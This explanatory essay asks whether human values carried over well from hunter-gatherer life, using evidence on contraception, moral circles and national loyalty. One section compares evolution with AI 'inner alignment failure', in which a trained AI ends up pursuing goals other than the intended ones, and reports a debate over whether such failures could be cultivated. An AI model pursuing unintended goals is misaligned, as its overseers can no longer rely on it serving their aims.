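# How to judge whether human values carried over well from ancestral to modern life

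## What it means for a value to carry over to a new environment

For most of their history, humans lived in small groups of hunter-gatherers, and most of the dispositions people inherit today took shape under those conditions. People now bring the same dispositions to contraceptives, nation states, strangers on other continents and factory farms. Whether human values carried over well is a question for moral philosophy that draws heavily on evolutionary biology and anthropology, and the answer depends on what "well" means. Using the values people hold now as the standard risks circularity, because the change being judged produced those values.

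A couple who love children might have two, care for them devotedly, and use contraception to avoid having a third. For nearly all of the human past, people who wanted sex and cared for the children that followed left descendants as a result. This couple have the same desires but have deliberately stopped them from producing more descendants. One observer may hold that their values have carried over intact, since they love their children as their ancestors did. Another may hold that the values have failed, since desires that used to produce descendants now produce fewer of them. The two observers can agree on every fact about the couple and still disagree about what should have carried over.

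### Natural selection and the ancestral environment

Natural selection is the process by which a heritable trait becomes more common because it helps its bearers to reproduce. Biologists call success in passing on genes reproductive fitness. Relatives share genes, so a trait can also spread by leading its bearer to help kin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* describes the wider measure, inclusive fitness, as an individual's own reproductive output plus the output of her kin, weighted by how closely they are related to her. In the simplified form of a rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, altruism towards kin evolves when

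*rb* > *c*

Here *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the loss to the helper, and *r* is the coefficient of relatedness between them, which is one half for full siblings. A disposition to give up one child of one's own to help a sibling will therefore spread only if the sibling gains more than two children.

The ancestral environment is the set of conditions, mostly life in small foraging groups, in which most evolved human dispositions took shape. In *The Past Explains the Present*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) define it as a "statistical composite" of the features of past surroundings that affected reproduction, each weighted by how often it occurred and how much it mattered. It is therefore not a particular place and time, such as the African savannah at some early date. The composite can contain any amount of variation, so if food was plentiful in some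 years and scarce in others, the description includes both. It also differs from one trait to the next, since different conditions shaped the eye and language.

Tooby and Cosmides were arguing against biologists who expected people to behave in ways that maximise their fitness in any circumstances. Robin Dunbar, whom they quote, had suggested in 1988 that the varied social behaviour of a species might come from applying a single rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, to different surroundings. Tooby and Cosmides objected that a person's genes are fixed at conception and were assembled by earlier selection, which the conditions that person later meets could not have influenced. Present surroundings only supply inputs to inherited mechanisms, so behaviour still raises fitness only where the present happens to resemble the past in the respects that matter to those mechanisms. The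 organism, they write, "blindly executes the programs it inherits". Evolutionary psychologists often call organisms adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers for this reason.

If this is right, the couple with two children want sex, feel affection for the children they have, and perhaps want rest and money, and each of these motives responds to its own cues. They would have no hidden aim of leaving descendants for contraception to frustrate.

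### Many rules fit the same past

Tooby and Cosmides illustrate the argument with incest avoidance. Inbreeding produces less healthy offspring, so our ancestors would have benefited from a mechanism that kept close relatives apart sexually. The mechanism could not detect shared genes directly, so it appears to rely on how long two people lived in close contact during the first several years of life. Long contact in infancy dampens later sexual interest. Among foragers, the children who grew up in such contact were mostly siblings, so the length of contact was a good cue to kinship.

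In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from the earliest age, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. The rules "avoid sex with your siblings" and "avoid sex with the people you grew up with" had fitted the ancestral cases about equally well. In the new environment of the kibbutz nursery, the two rules implied different behaviour, and what people did matched the second.

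Anyone who learns from examples meets the same difficulty. A pupil asked to continue the series 2, 4, 8 may answer 16, because each number doubles the last. Another may answer 14, because the formula *n*² − *n* + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 when *n* is 1, 2 and 3. A fourth number would rule out at least one of these rules, but infinitely many others would still fit. Going from past cases to new ones is called generalisation, and the past cases alone cannot show that a generalisation is right. For the pupil, the right rule is usually the one the teacher intended. Natural selection has no intentions, so it is much less clear what could determine the right generalisation for evolved dispositions.

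### Source value, extension and standard

A source value is one that we take to have existed in the ancestral environment and to have carried over from it. An extension is how people apply that value to a case the ancestral environment did not contain. A standard is a rule for deciding which extensions count as correct. An extension that meets the standard in use is a faithful generalisation, and a change in values that fails it is value drift. Without a standard, calling a change drift means only that something changed.

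There are at least four candidates for the source value. The simplest is a selection pressure, meaning that people with certain traits left more descendants than others did. People in the past didn't have to value this outcome or even think of it, so calling it a source value stretches the word. A second candidate is a drive, such as hunger, lust or tenderness towards infants, which is closer to what "value" ordinarily means. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example. Evolution gave its author hunger, and he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. Here the drive is the source value and eating the cheese is part of the extension.

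The source might instead be an explicit norm, a rule that people stated and enforced, such as "provide for your children" or "do not steal". Or it might be a concept that people used to frame their norms, such as kinship, fairness or cruelty, which may leave some later cases undecided. If the source is a selection pressure, the couple's contraception looks like a departure from it. If the source is a drive to cherish one's children, or a norm of providing for them, the couple may be doing as well as any parents ever have. The two observers disagree largely because each has picked a source without saying so.

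### Faithful, good and adaptive

A change in values can be faithful to its source, good, or adaptive, meaning that it raises reproductive fitness under present conditions. People tend to confuse these three properties, but a change can have any one of them without the other two.

Suppose a man in a modern city learns that someone has badly injured his brother, and he shoots the attacker. He is following an old norm. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) cites a survey of 168 societies, in which 90 regarded vengeance by the kin group as legitimate and 38 regarded it as a moral duty. But most people would call the shooting wrong, and a long prison sentence will not help the man or his brother reproduce.

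An official passes over his unemployed brother and appoints a better-qualified stranger to a post. If the source value is the norm of favouring one's family, the appointment violates it and also deprives the official's family of an income. Most citizens of a modern state would still think the appointment was good.

A change in behavior can be adaptive without being ethical or preserving an earlier norm. For example, fertility doctors have secretly used their own sperm to treat patients, and some have fathered dozens of children this way. Few other things a man can do would raise his reproductive fitness as much. But it seriously wronged the patients, and it has little in common with the norm that a father protects and provides for his children.

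Of the three verdicts, only faithfulness depends on the choice of source value. If the source is a selection pressure, the doctors become the most faithful people in these examples, but the other two verdicts don't change. So an argument that moves from one verdict to another might be defensible, but it needs a further premise. Someone who condemns contraception because sex exists for reproduction has moved from "unfaithful" to "bad", and someone who calls kindness to distant strangers a malfunction because it does not benefit the giver's genes has moved from "not adaptive" to "unfaithful".

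The words "adaptation" and "adaptive" are also easy to confuse, but the first refers to a trait's history and the second to its present effects. Although an adaptation leads people who shared a kibbutz nursery to avoid each other as sexual partners, Tooby and Cosmides point out that this avoidance is not especially adaptive.

### How little is known about ancestral values

All this assumes that we know what the source values were, but the evidence is thin. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* explains that artefacts give an increasingly detailed record of material culture but allow only limited inferences about social matters. *The origins of human cumulative culture* traces the foraging way of life back about two million years, to a time of more persistent tool use and more varied diets, but notes that nobody can reconstruct its evolution in full detail.

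According to *Reconstructing social networks of Late Glacial and Holocene hunter–gatherers*, mobile foragers usually lived in bands of 20 to 40 people from several families, and the bands belonged to larger regional groups whose members met and exchanged information. Their politics are less certain. The same paper cites an argument by David Wengrow and David Graeber that societies of the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, were flexible enough to have both hierarchical and egalitarian arrangements. If that is right, neither deference to leaders nor resistance to them was the single ancestral attitude.

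Researchers fill the gaps with evidence from recent foragers. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* gives this practice some support. It compares the Palanan Agta of the Philippines with the Ache, the Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi, who live on other continents, and finds similar camp sizes, residence patterns and degrees of kinship within groups. But the paper also lists reasons why such peoples do not represent all past foragers. Many of them may live on marginal land because farmers had no use for it. Anthropologists have concentrated on groups that eat food soon after they obtain it, and have neglected settled foragers with defensible resources, among whom inequality was often greater. Living foragers also deal with farming neighbours and states, which did not exist for most of their distant predecessors. *From Veld to Coast* describes a continuing dispute among archaeologists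 over the use of accounts of the Kalahari San, some of which were gathered under exploitative conditions. *Human uniqueness?* calls living foragers "imperfect representatives of the past" but concludes that there is no better evidence of its kind. That paper is about birth and death rates, but its conclusion seems about right for values too.

How much this ignorance matters depends on the source value. It matters less for drives, which people still have, than for forgotten norms, which leave no trace in living people. Tooby and Cosmides argue that an adaptation is a record of the conditions that shaped it, so that researchers can learn about the past by studying people today.

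### Cooperative norms in 60 societies

One way around the problem is to look for norms found in every society, since these are more likely to be old. Curry and colleagues carried out the most systematic search for them. Their theory is that morality is a collection of solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. It predicts that people will consider seven kinds of cooperative behaviour morally good wherever they arise.

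To test this, they used a digital archive of ethnographies and a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world. The archive held at least 1,200 pages of reliable material on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer with a working knowledge of the language had lived there for more than a year. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs on moral matters from 603 sources. Two of them read every paragraph for signs that people considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then assessed the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. The two sets of codes differed on 1,278 of 9,982 decisions, and the coders settled the differences by discussion.

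They ended with 962 observations, of which 961 were positive.

| Behaviour | Passages that treat it as good | Share of the 60 societies |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 218 | 90% |
| Helping kin | 214 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 58% |
| Being brave | 101 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 15% |

The only exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft as a show of dominance. In seven other passages, the Chuuk approve of respect for property.

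The near-unanimity is impressive, though positive results were fairly easy to get because a bare mention of "family loyalty" counted as approval. Even so, a society that condemned helping kin should have stood out, and none did. The lower percentages are weaker evidence, because societies with more paragraphs in the archive also showed more of the seven values. Many of the gaps probably reflect what ethnographers happened to write down.

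The study is indirect evidence about the ancestral environment. Its sample includes Koreans, Serbs and Highland Scots as well as foragers such as the Mbuti, and a norm can be universal because every society faces the same problem and solves it independently. A smaller survey by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, which the paper cites, covered only forager societies, ten that he judged comparable to those of the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 11,700 years ago. All ten favoured altruism towards kin, but he found evidence in only five that cheating was considered morally deviant. The list of seven is also incomplete. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people everywhere also moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, which he thought cooperation could not fully explain.

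A bigger difficulty is that people who share a norm can still disagree about how to apply it. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, two other commentators, described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another for a joint reward. The player who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, and the other thought it fairer to divide it equally. Both accepted that one should be fair. Curry and colleagues recorded whether a norm was present, but not how strongly people held it, what they did when it conflicted with another norm, or how widely it applied. For example, their coding guide describes respect for property as not stealing, "from your group at least", which leaves open whether the norm covers outsiders.

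## Three modern changes to be judged: contraception, wider moral circles and loyalty to large groups

Disagreements about what a value covers are easier to see in particular cases. Contraception, the widening of moral concern and loyalty to nations each involve a disposition that people very probably had in the ancestral environment, now acting in conditions that did not exist there. Researchers have measured all three changes, some much better than others. Each change can be interpreted as the old value in new surroundings or as a break with it.

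### Contraception

The dispositions relevant to contraception are sexual desire and tenderness towards infants. Foragers had fewer children than biology allows because long breastfeeding suppresses ovulation, which spaces out births. But they had no easy, reliable way to have sex without risking pregnancy, which hundreds of millions of couples now have.

Demographers usually track the result with the total fertility rate. This is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if she gave birth at each age at a given year's rate for women of that age. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) puts the world figure at 2.2 in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990 and 4.8 in 1970. A population with low mortality and no migration needs about 2.1 to keep its size in the long run. Of the 237 countries and areas in the data, 131, with 68% of the world's people, have fallen below that level.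 They include India and Brazil as well as the United States and most of Europe. In China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine the rate is below 1.0.

These estimates may be slightly too high. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who adjusted the United Nations figures for recent birth registrations. They calculate that world fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19, and that the level needed to replace the world's population is about 2.20, since mortality and sex ratios vary between countries. They acknowledge that the gap is well within measurement error. The decline itself is not in dispute, and the exact year fertility falls below replacement makes no difference to a judgement about values.

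Modern contraceptives explain only part of the change. According to the United Nations, fertility in Europe and Northern America began to fall in the nineteenth century and had largely finished falling by the early or middle twentieth. The contraceptive pill reached the market only in 1960. Couples had already been limiting their families by marrying late, abstaining, withdrawing before ejaculation and, in some cases, resorting to abortion. Many people evidently wanted smaller families before the pill made it much easier to have them.

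The number of surviving children has also fallen less than the number of births. Human numbers grew very slowly for most of prehistory, so women cannot have averaged many more than two children who lived to become parents, however many they bore. A couple who raise two children to adulthood today have about as many surviving children as ancestral couples did. Unlike ancestral couples, most of them could raise four or five but decide not to.

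UNFPA, the United Nations agency for sexual and reproductive health, asked some 14,000 people how many children they wanted, in 14 countries that together hold over a third of the world's population. The most common answer was two. *The "real fertility crisis"*, a commentary by the advocacy group Population Connection, gives more of the results. About 15% of respondents wanted three children, around 10% wanted one, and a similar share wanted four or more. Only 7% of men and 8% of women wanted none. In South Korea, 42% of men and 40% of women chose two as their ideal, though the fertility rate there is less than half that.

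UNFPA (2025) reports that one in five respondents expected not to have the number of children they wanted, and that 40% of those over 50 had not had the number they wanted. Most people who expect not to have the number they want expect to have too few, according to UNFPA's *Fertility fallacy*, though some expect to have too many. One adult in three had experienced an unintended pregnancy. More than half the respondents named economic problems as a barrier to having the children they wanted.

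The agency concludes that the trouble is a lack of choice and that people still want children. This seems right about South Korea, and about the many people over 50 who wanted a child they never had, but it explains much less of the worldwide fall. If every respondent had the family they wanted, the average would still be far below the 4.8 births of 1970, so most of the decline since then must reflect a wish for smaller families. People also probably adjust their ideal to what their neighbours have and what they think they can afford, so their answers reflect modern conditions and cannot show what the same people would have wanted in a foraging camp.

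Someone who sees contraception as a continuation of ancestral values can point out that people's desires have hardly changed. People still want sex, companionship and children who do well, and they have always had to balance the number of children against the care each one gets. On this view, a mother who spaces her births with a contraceptive implant does deliberately, and more reliably, what breastfeeding did for her ancestors.

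Someone who sees a departure can accept all of that and still point out that women in the richest societies in history now have fewer than two children on average. People have deliberately broken the link between wanting sex and having descendants. How much that matters depends on whether one thinks reproductive success, or the purpose of the sexual drive, is what should have carried over. The people in UNFPA's survey who wanted a child and never had one are a problem for the first description, because an old desire of their own has gone unmet. But they are a minority, and a couple who wanted two children and had two is more typical.

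### Wider moral circles

Ancestral humans cared most about their relatives and the people they lived with. Their attitudes toward outsiders are harder to establish, and probably depended on whether the outsiders were trading partners, in-laws or enemies. Modern people are connected to far more people and animals. They read about famines on other continents, buy clothes from factories they will never see, and eat animals that spend their whole lives indoors.

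The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts morally. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the phrase. His 1981 book *The Expanding Circle* argues that altruism began as an evolved tendency to protect one's kin and community and has since spread outwards, mainly through reasoning. Singer took the image from the Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky, who described benevolence as extending first to the family alone, then to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. The thesis combines a factual claim that the circle has grown with a value judgement that this growth is progress.

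There is plenty of evidence that moral circles have widened. Slavery, once legal across most of the world, is now illegal almost everywhere. Kirkland (2022) cites a 10- to 50-fold drop in violent deaths in Europe between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century, and says that the modern low in violence has coincided with a considerable expansion of moral concern. Fewer killings are only indirect evidence of wider concern, since better policing would also reduce them. Some recent legal changes are more direct evidence. Spain took steps in 2008 to give great apes a right to life and to freedom from torture, and in 2012 New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person with interests of its own.

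Those two examples come from *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016), which measures how much individuals differ in the size of their moral circles. Earlier questionnaires had asked people to mark each being as inside or outside the circle. Crimston and colleagues thought this too crude, because someone may feel strongly obliged to a sister, mildly obliged to a foreigner and barely obliged to a chicken. Their Moral Expansiveness Scale therefore has four zones. Respondents place a being in the inner circle, which scores 3, if they accept a moral obligation to ensure its welfare and a personal responsibility for how it is treated. The outer circle scores 2, the fringes of moral concern score 1, and anything outside the boundary scores 0.

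Respondents place 30 entities, three from each of ten categories: family and friends, the ingroup, outgroups, revered people, stigmatised people, villains, animals of high sentience, animals of low sentience, plants, and the environment. Total scores can range from 0 to 90. In the first of six studies, the researchers recruited 126 Americans online and excluded nine who failed attention checks or did not do the task properly. The remaining 117 had a mean score of 44.21, with a standard deviation of 12.30, and the highest score was 67 points above the lowest.

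Nearly everyone put family and friends at the centre. The ingroup came next, followed by revered people, stigmatised people and outgroups. More sentient animals ranked highest among the non-human categories, ahead of the environment, less sentient animals and plants. Villains came last. Scores had no significant relationship with age, sex, religiosity or political conservatism, although a weak relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of 117.

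The ranking suggests that people who care about distant beings have mostly added them to an older set of concerns without changing who matters most to them. The total score is less informative, because it mixes the number of beings a person cares about with how much she cares. A person who puts 15 entities in the inner circle and excludes the other 15 scores 45, the same as a person who puts 15 in the outer circle and 15 on the fringes and so excludes nobody. Because the study took place at one time in one country, it cannot show that anybody's circle has grown.

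People's answers to a questionnaire may also have little to do with their behaviour. Crimston and colleagues found in their later studies that the scale predicted volunteering and a stated willingness to sacrifice one's life for others, even after they controlled for established measures such as empathy and moral identity. But highly sentient animals rank above every other non-human category in a country where most people eat meat from factory farms. Either the concern is real and people fail to act on it, or they can express it without giving anything up. Factory farming doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's moral circle shrank, however, because farm animals may never have been far inside it, and modern methods have made it possible to harm many more of them.

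None of the scale's ten categories is for gods, ancestors or the dead. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that such omissions make moral history look more like steady expansion than it was. Gwern points out that supernatural beings once took up a large part of the moral circle, and in some societies perhaps most of it. Greek cities consulted oracles on affairs of state, and people gave the gods land, food and works of art. In one ancient Greek story, the god Pan complains to a messenger that the city has neglected his sacrifices, and the authorities listen respectfully to the messenger's report and put the matter right. Hardly any modern government would change its plans to avoid offending a god, and builders in Iceland go ahead despite objections on behalf of elves.

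People also give the dead less moral weight than they once did. Greek and Roman families valued land partly because their ancestors were buried in it, and they owed those ancestors regular offerings. In many societies, wealthy people could pay for prayers to continue indefinitely after their deaths. Modern courts are suspicious of arrangements that bind the living forever, families sell their estates when the price is right, and many people cannot name their great-grandparents. Europeans dug up thousands of Egyptian mummies and turned some of them into paint. Gwern argues that sacred places and prisoners have lost moral standing too. In the case of prisoners, he thinks long solitary confinement and widespread rape in American prisons compare badly with the measured floggings of earlier centuries. He finds no steady trend on abortion and infanticide, which societies have required, banned and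 permitted at different times.

An obvious reply is that people stopped believing in the gods rather than stopped caring about them. Gwern quotes a version of this argument from C. S. Lewis, who denied that the end of witch trials was a moral advance, since we no longer think witches exist. Lewis compared us to a man who stops setting mousetraps because he believes there are no mice in the house. If giving up a false belief does not count as moral progress, it should not count as moral decline either, and losing belief in the gods is not evidence about how generous people are.

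The reply works fairly well for gods. It also weakens Singer's side, because part of the widening may rest on changed beliefs in the same way. Someone who learns that animals feel pain may extend her concern to them without changing any principle. The reply works less well for the dead, because nobody doubts that our great-grandparents existed, or that they wanted things for their graves, their land and their descendants. Many people now think that the dead cannot be harmed, but that is partly a view about what counts as harm, which empirical evidence could not settle. So Gwern seems right that the circle has changed shape as well as size. Most living humans and some animals are further in than they were, while many beings that earlier societies honoured have dropped out. Most of his evidence concerns farming and literate societies, so it can only suggest what foragers believed.

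The wider moral circle is a continuation if the source value is concern for anyone who can suffer. Our ancestors applied that concern to the people whose suffering they could see and do something about, and we apply it to more beings because we can see and help more of them. Family is prominent in the scale's results, which fits this account because the old attachments have survived.

The wider moral circle looks like a departure if the source is a norm of looking after one's own. That norm sets who comes first, and anyone who gives money to strangers abroad while a cousin struggles with the rent has broken it. To a society whose most important duties were to its ancestors, the modern circle might look like a collapse. A member of that society could learn everything Crimston and colleagues found and see no reason to change her mind.

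### Loyalty to large groups

Foragers lived in small bands and knew most of the people they relied on, or at least knew someone who knew them. Helping one's group was among the more widespread norms in Curry and colleagues' survey. Modern states ask their citizens for similar help on behalf of millions of people, and in India and China more than a billion. Citizens pay taxes that benefit strangers, and many have died for strangers in wars.

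The best-known account of what such a group is comes from the historian Benedict Anderson, whose 1983 book *Imagined Communities* defines a nation as a political community that its members imagine as limited and sovereign. He called it imagined because even in the smallest nation most members will never meet or hear of one another, yet each has a picture of the whole. Newspapers and novels in a shared language helped create that picture, since a reader could assume that thousands of strangers were reading the same thing on the same morning. Anderson thought that any community larger than a village where people meet face to face has to be imagined, and perhaps even the village, so he did not mean that nations are fake. His evidence is historical and does not measure how strongly people feel loyalty to a nation, or how little it takes to make them feel it.

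Experiments by the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues, from the early 1970s, suggest that people need very little reason to favour their own group. In the first, 64 schoolboys from Bristol, aged 14 and 15, estimated the number of dots on a series of slides. The experimenters said they were dividing the boys into two groups by performance, but actually did so at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between pairs of other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could never give money to himself. When the two boys in a pair came from different groups, most boys gave more to the one from their own group.

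In a second experiment, 48 boys were told that they had been grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. This time the payment tables made it possible to tell different motives apart. In one table, a boy could give 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to a member of the other, give 7 to his own and 1 to the other, or choose a step in between. The first option gave his own group the most points, and the second gave it the largest lead. The boys' choices leaned towards the lead, even though it left their own group with less money.

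These results have held up in many later versions, but what they mean is less certain. In 1993 David Karp and colleagues told some participants that they would receive a fixed payment whatever the others decided, and the favouritism disappeared. The original boys may have been generous to their own group because they expected its members to be generous in return, which would make the disposition closer to reciprocity than to loyalty for its own sake. Either way, a trivial label was enough to trigger it among people with no shared history as a group, so a flag would easily trigger it too. However, the boys were only dividing a few pence, which is very different from dying for one's country.

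Research on identity fusion examines extreme loyalty to a group. The psychologist William Swann and his colleagues show people a series of pictures of two circles, one for the self and one for the group, ranging from fully separate to fully overlapping. They call people who choose the full overlap fused with the group. In experiments from 2010, they asked Spaniards to imagine a runaway trolley about to kill several people. Fused participants were more willing than others to say they would jump in front of it to save fellow Spaniards. They were willing to do the same for other Europeans, but not for Americans.

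A larger project from 2014 found that fused people in many countries endorsed extreme sacrifices for their nation. Yet when asked which group they would be most inclined to die for, most participants chose a small one, such as the family. To test what makes a large group feel like a small one, the researchers drew fused people's attention to either genes or core values that their compatriots shared. Those people became more willing to fight and die for the country. They also saw their compatriots as more like family, which appeared to account for part of the increase in willingness.

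Answers to imaginary dilemmas are weak evidence about real sacrifice, so it helps to study people who have risked their lives. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, with Swann and others, surveyed 179 Libyan revolutionaries during the 2011 uprising. Almost all reported fusion with their families and with their own battalions. When they had to choose the group they were most fused with, nearly half the frontline fighters chose their battalion over their family. Men who had served in support roles did so less often. A battalion of volunteers who have come under fire together is much closer to a foraging band than to a nation, so the strongest evidence for loyalty to the point of death comes from a group that the old disposition would fit rather well.

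Large societies also rely on rules that treat everyone alike, and these can conflict with loyalty to any group. In a 2019 paper, the economist Benjamin Enke studied such rules using an atlas of more than a thousand societies before industrialisation. He scored each society on how tightly kinship bound its members, based on signs such as whether extended families lived together and whether people traced descent through only one parent's line. He then compared the scores with the moral attitudes of present-day populations descended from those societies. Populations whose ancestors had tight kinship put more weight on loyalty to their own community and relied more on shame and revenge to enforce good behaviour, while those whose ancestors had loose kinship leaned towards moral rules that apply to everyone and towards guilt.

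This is a correlation, and other differences between the societies could explain some of it. The tight-kinship societies also don't represent the ancestral environment, since most of the peoples in the atlas farmed or herded. But Enke's results suggest that loyalty to kin and fairness to strangers partly conflict, as they did for the official who passed over his brother.

Patriotism is the old loyalty on a larger scale if the source value is attachment to whichever group one belongs to, as indicated by a common language, rituals and dangers. Nations supply all of these, and the experiments show that people respond to them readily. But the source value may instead have been loyalty to particular people, who would notice if you failed them and might one day save your life. A nation of 50 million cannot offer that. On this second view, a soldier who calls his compatriots brothers has transferred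 to strangers a feeling that was originally for people he knew, and the fusion studies show how the transfer happens. Swann's findings support both views equally well.

### What separates the two descriptions

In all three cases, the more broadly someone states the ancestral value, the more the modern behavior looks like a continuation of it rather than a departure. A couple who stop at two children can still follow "care for your children", but not "raise as many children as you can". Caring about a stranger or a pig fits a concern for those who suffer, but goes well beyond a concern for one's own people. A value can also be stated too broadly, like "care about something", which would survive almost any change, or too narrowly, like "share this kill with these eleven people", which would not survive the death of one of them.

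More evidence would help less than one might expect. Some factual questions remain open, especially about what foragers thought of outsiders. But suppose archaeologists somehow recovered a complete record of one band's feelings over a century, and it showed great tenderness towards every stranger who came to the camp and none towards people the band had only heard of. One reader would conclude that these people cared about anybody they met, and that television now lets people meet strangers all over the world. Another would conclude that their concern depended on meeting face to face, and that a charity appeal on a screen exploits it. The record would fit both readings, because the band never had to decide what it owed to someone seen only on a screen.

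## Judging by present values, and why the argument is circular

Most people would consult their own values to decide what the band's kindness implies about the stranger on the screen. Anyone who thinks suffering matters wherever it occurs will say that kindness requires sending the money. The simplest standard is therefore that an extension of an old value is correct if people today approve of it.

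The three modern changes do fairly well by this standard. Most people now think couples should decide for themselves how many children to have, and admire those who help strangers abroad. They usually approve of national loyalty when it means paying taxes or defending the country, but less often when it means invading a neighbour. Farm animals remain the awkward case, because what people say about them doesn't match what they buy.

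People today also disagree with one another. The Catholic Church teaches that contraception is wrong, some voters think their government owes nothing to foreigners, and many vegans think nearly everyone else is doing something seriously wrong. "Present values" therefore has to mean the values of some particular group, usually the speaker's own. But the standard would have a deeper problem even if everyone agreed.

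### The argument in steps

The case for optimism usually runs something like this:

1. People in the ancestral environment cared about kindness, their children and fairness.
2. People today still care about kindness, their children and fairness.
3. These are good values, and they matter more than any that people have lost along the way.
4. If the values that matter most have survived, human values carried over well.
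5. Therefore, human values carried over well.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims that evidence could in principle refute, and they are probably true if we state the values broadly enough. The argument becomes circular at step 3. It is supposed to test our present values, which step 2 describes, but step 3 uses those same values to decide which surviving values count and which lost ones don't. We no longer care much about the values we have lost, so they were unlikely to appear on the list.

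Many societies have accepted vengeance, but modern states punish it, and hardly anyone counts its decline as evidence that human values carried over badly. A different society could have kept the blood feud and its duties to the dead but lost all interest in treating strangers fairly. Its members could run the same five steps with "vengeance, courage and respect for our ancestors" in place of our list. Like us, they would conclude that their own values had carried over well, and they would think ours had drifted.

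We could avoid this by choosing the list without consulting present values. For instance, we could take all seven cooperative norms from the survey of 60 societies, including bravery and deference to superiors, and ask how much weight people give each of them now. Modern people might well score poorly, since many are proud of not deferring to anyone. But this would only measure how much has survived. To judge whether a loss of deference is a failure or an improvement, we would need a further standard, and our present values would be the most readily available source.

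### The second bullet

A similar argument has come up in debates about artificial intelligence. Researchers worry that an AI trained towards one goal will end up pursuing another, which they call an inner alignment failure. They often cite humans as an example, because natural selection favoured reproduction but produced creatures who want many other things. In one online discussion, an optimist used the same example to defend such failures. The optimist argued that if human values came from an inner alignment failure, then such a failure is the only process we know of that has produced them. Perhaps, the optimist suggested, researchers should stop trying to prevent these failures and learn to bring about the kind that leads to values humans could live with.

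A critic replied that evolution happened to produce human values without aiming at them, and that they look like a target only because they are ours. If evolution ran again, we could expect it to produce values of some kind, but we have no reason to expect them to match ours. The critic also suspected that similar evolutionary pressures could produce many sets of values that serve reproduction about equally well, and that a world built to satisfy one set might be nearly worthless to creatures with another.

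A defender of the optimist agreed that most runs of evolution would not arrive at human values. But the defender thought the more relevant process happens within each person, as inborn rewards such as the pleasure of sweet food shape what a child grows up to value. That process has run billions of times, so there are many cases to learn from. Neither the optimist nor the defender proposed rerunning evolution and hoping for a good result.

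This seems a reasonable point about AI. If billions of people develop broadly compatible values, then the process inside each person may be less fragile than the single case of evolution suggests. But it doesn't help the five-step argument, because agreement among people is evidence that the process is consistent, not that their values carried over well. People also have very similar genes and grow up in societies that influence one another, so we would expect them to approve of each other's values whatever those values turned out to be.

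The critic suggested a better test but had little hope that anyone could carry it out yet. The test would simulate the evolution of a social species twice and check whether the creatures from the first run approved of the world produced by the second. They could easily fail to approve of it, whereas we would expect creatures from almost any run to approve of their own world.

### Random change that looks like progress

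The same problem affects claims about moral progress over recorded history. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) lists some reasons to think that societies improve. Many cultures used to celebrate wars of conquest and name their children after Alexander the Great, whereas most people now condemn such wars. People also condemn mass killing more widely than they used to. A sceptic can answer that anyone who accepts the moral views of her own time will find them better than earlier ones. Schwitzgebel calls this "pretty close to just being an analytic truth", meaning that it is nearly true by definition.

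He makes the sceptic's position precise by imagining that a culture's values vary along 26 dimensions, each running from −1 to +1. One society might value racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. Under what he calls the Random Walk Theory, these numbers change over time with no overall direction. Under the Arc of History Theory, they tend to move, slowly and with setbacks, towards the values that are objectively best.

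A short calculation shows why the first theory is hard to rule out by looking back. Suppose that a society's position on one value changes by a random step each century. The steps are independent, they average zero, and they all have the same variance, σ². Variances of independent steps add up, so over *k* centuries the change has variance *k*σ². The typical distance between the old position and the new one, measured as a root mean square, is therefore

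√*k* × σ

If we measure distance in units of σ, so that a typical step has length 1, the past looks like this from today:

| Centuries before today | Typical distance from today's value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0 |

Nothing in the model steers values towards the present, although the table makes past values seem to approach ours at an increasing rate. The gap closes by about 0.2 of a step between five centuries ago and four, and by a whole step in the last century. People who lived five centuries ago could have drawn up the same table with their own values in the bottom row. They would also have been wrong to expect the trend to continue, since our values are typically 2.2 steps from theirs. By the same reasoning, the values of people five centuries from now will typically be 2.2 steps from ours, and our age will look unenlightened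 in their table.

These are typical distances, and any single value can behave differently. If the steps follow a normal distribution, there is a one in four chance that a given value was closer to its present position five centuries ago than one century ago. Such exceptions are much rarer when we look at many values together. With 26 independent values and straight-line distance, there is less than a one in a thousand chance that the society of five centuries ago was closer to us overall than the society of one century ago. A sceptic can therefore accept that past values, taken together, look more like ours the closer they are to the present.

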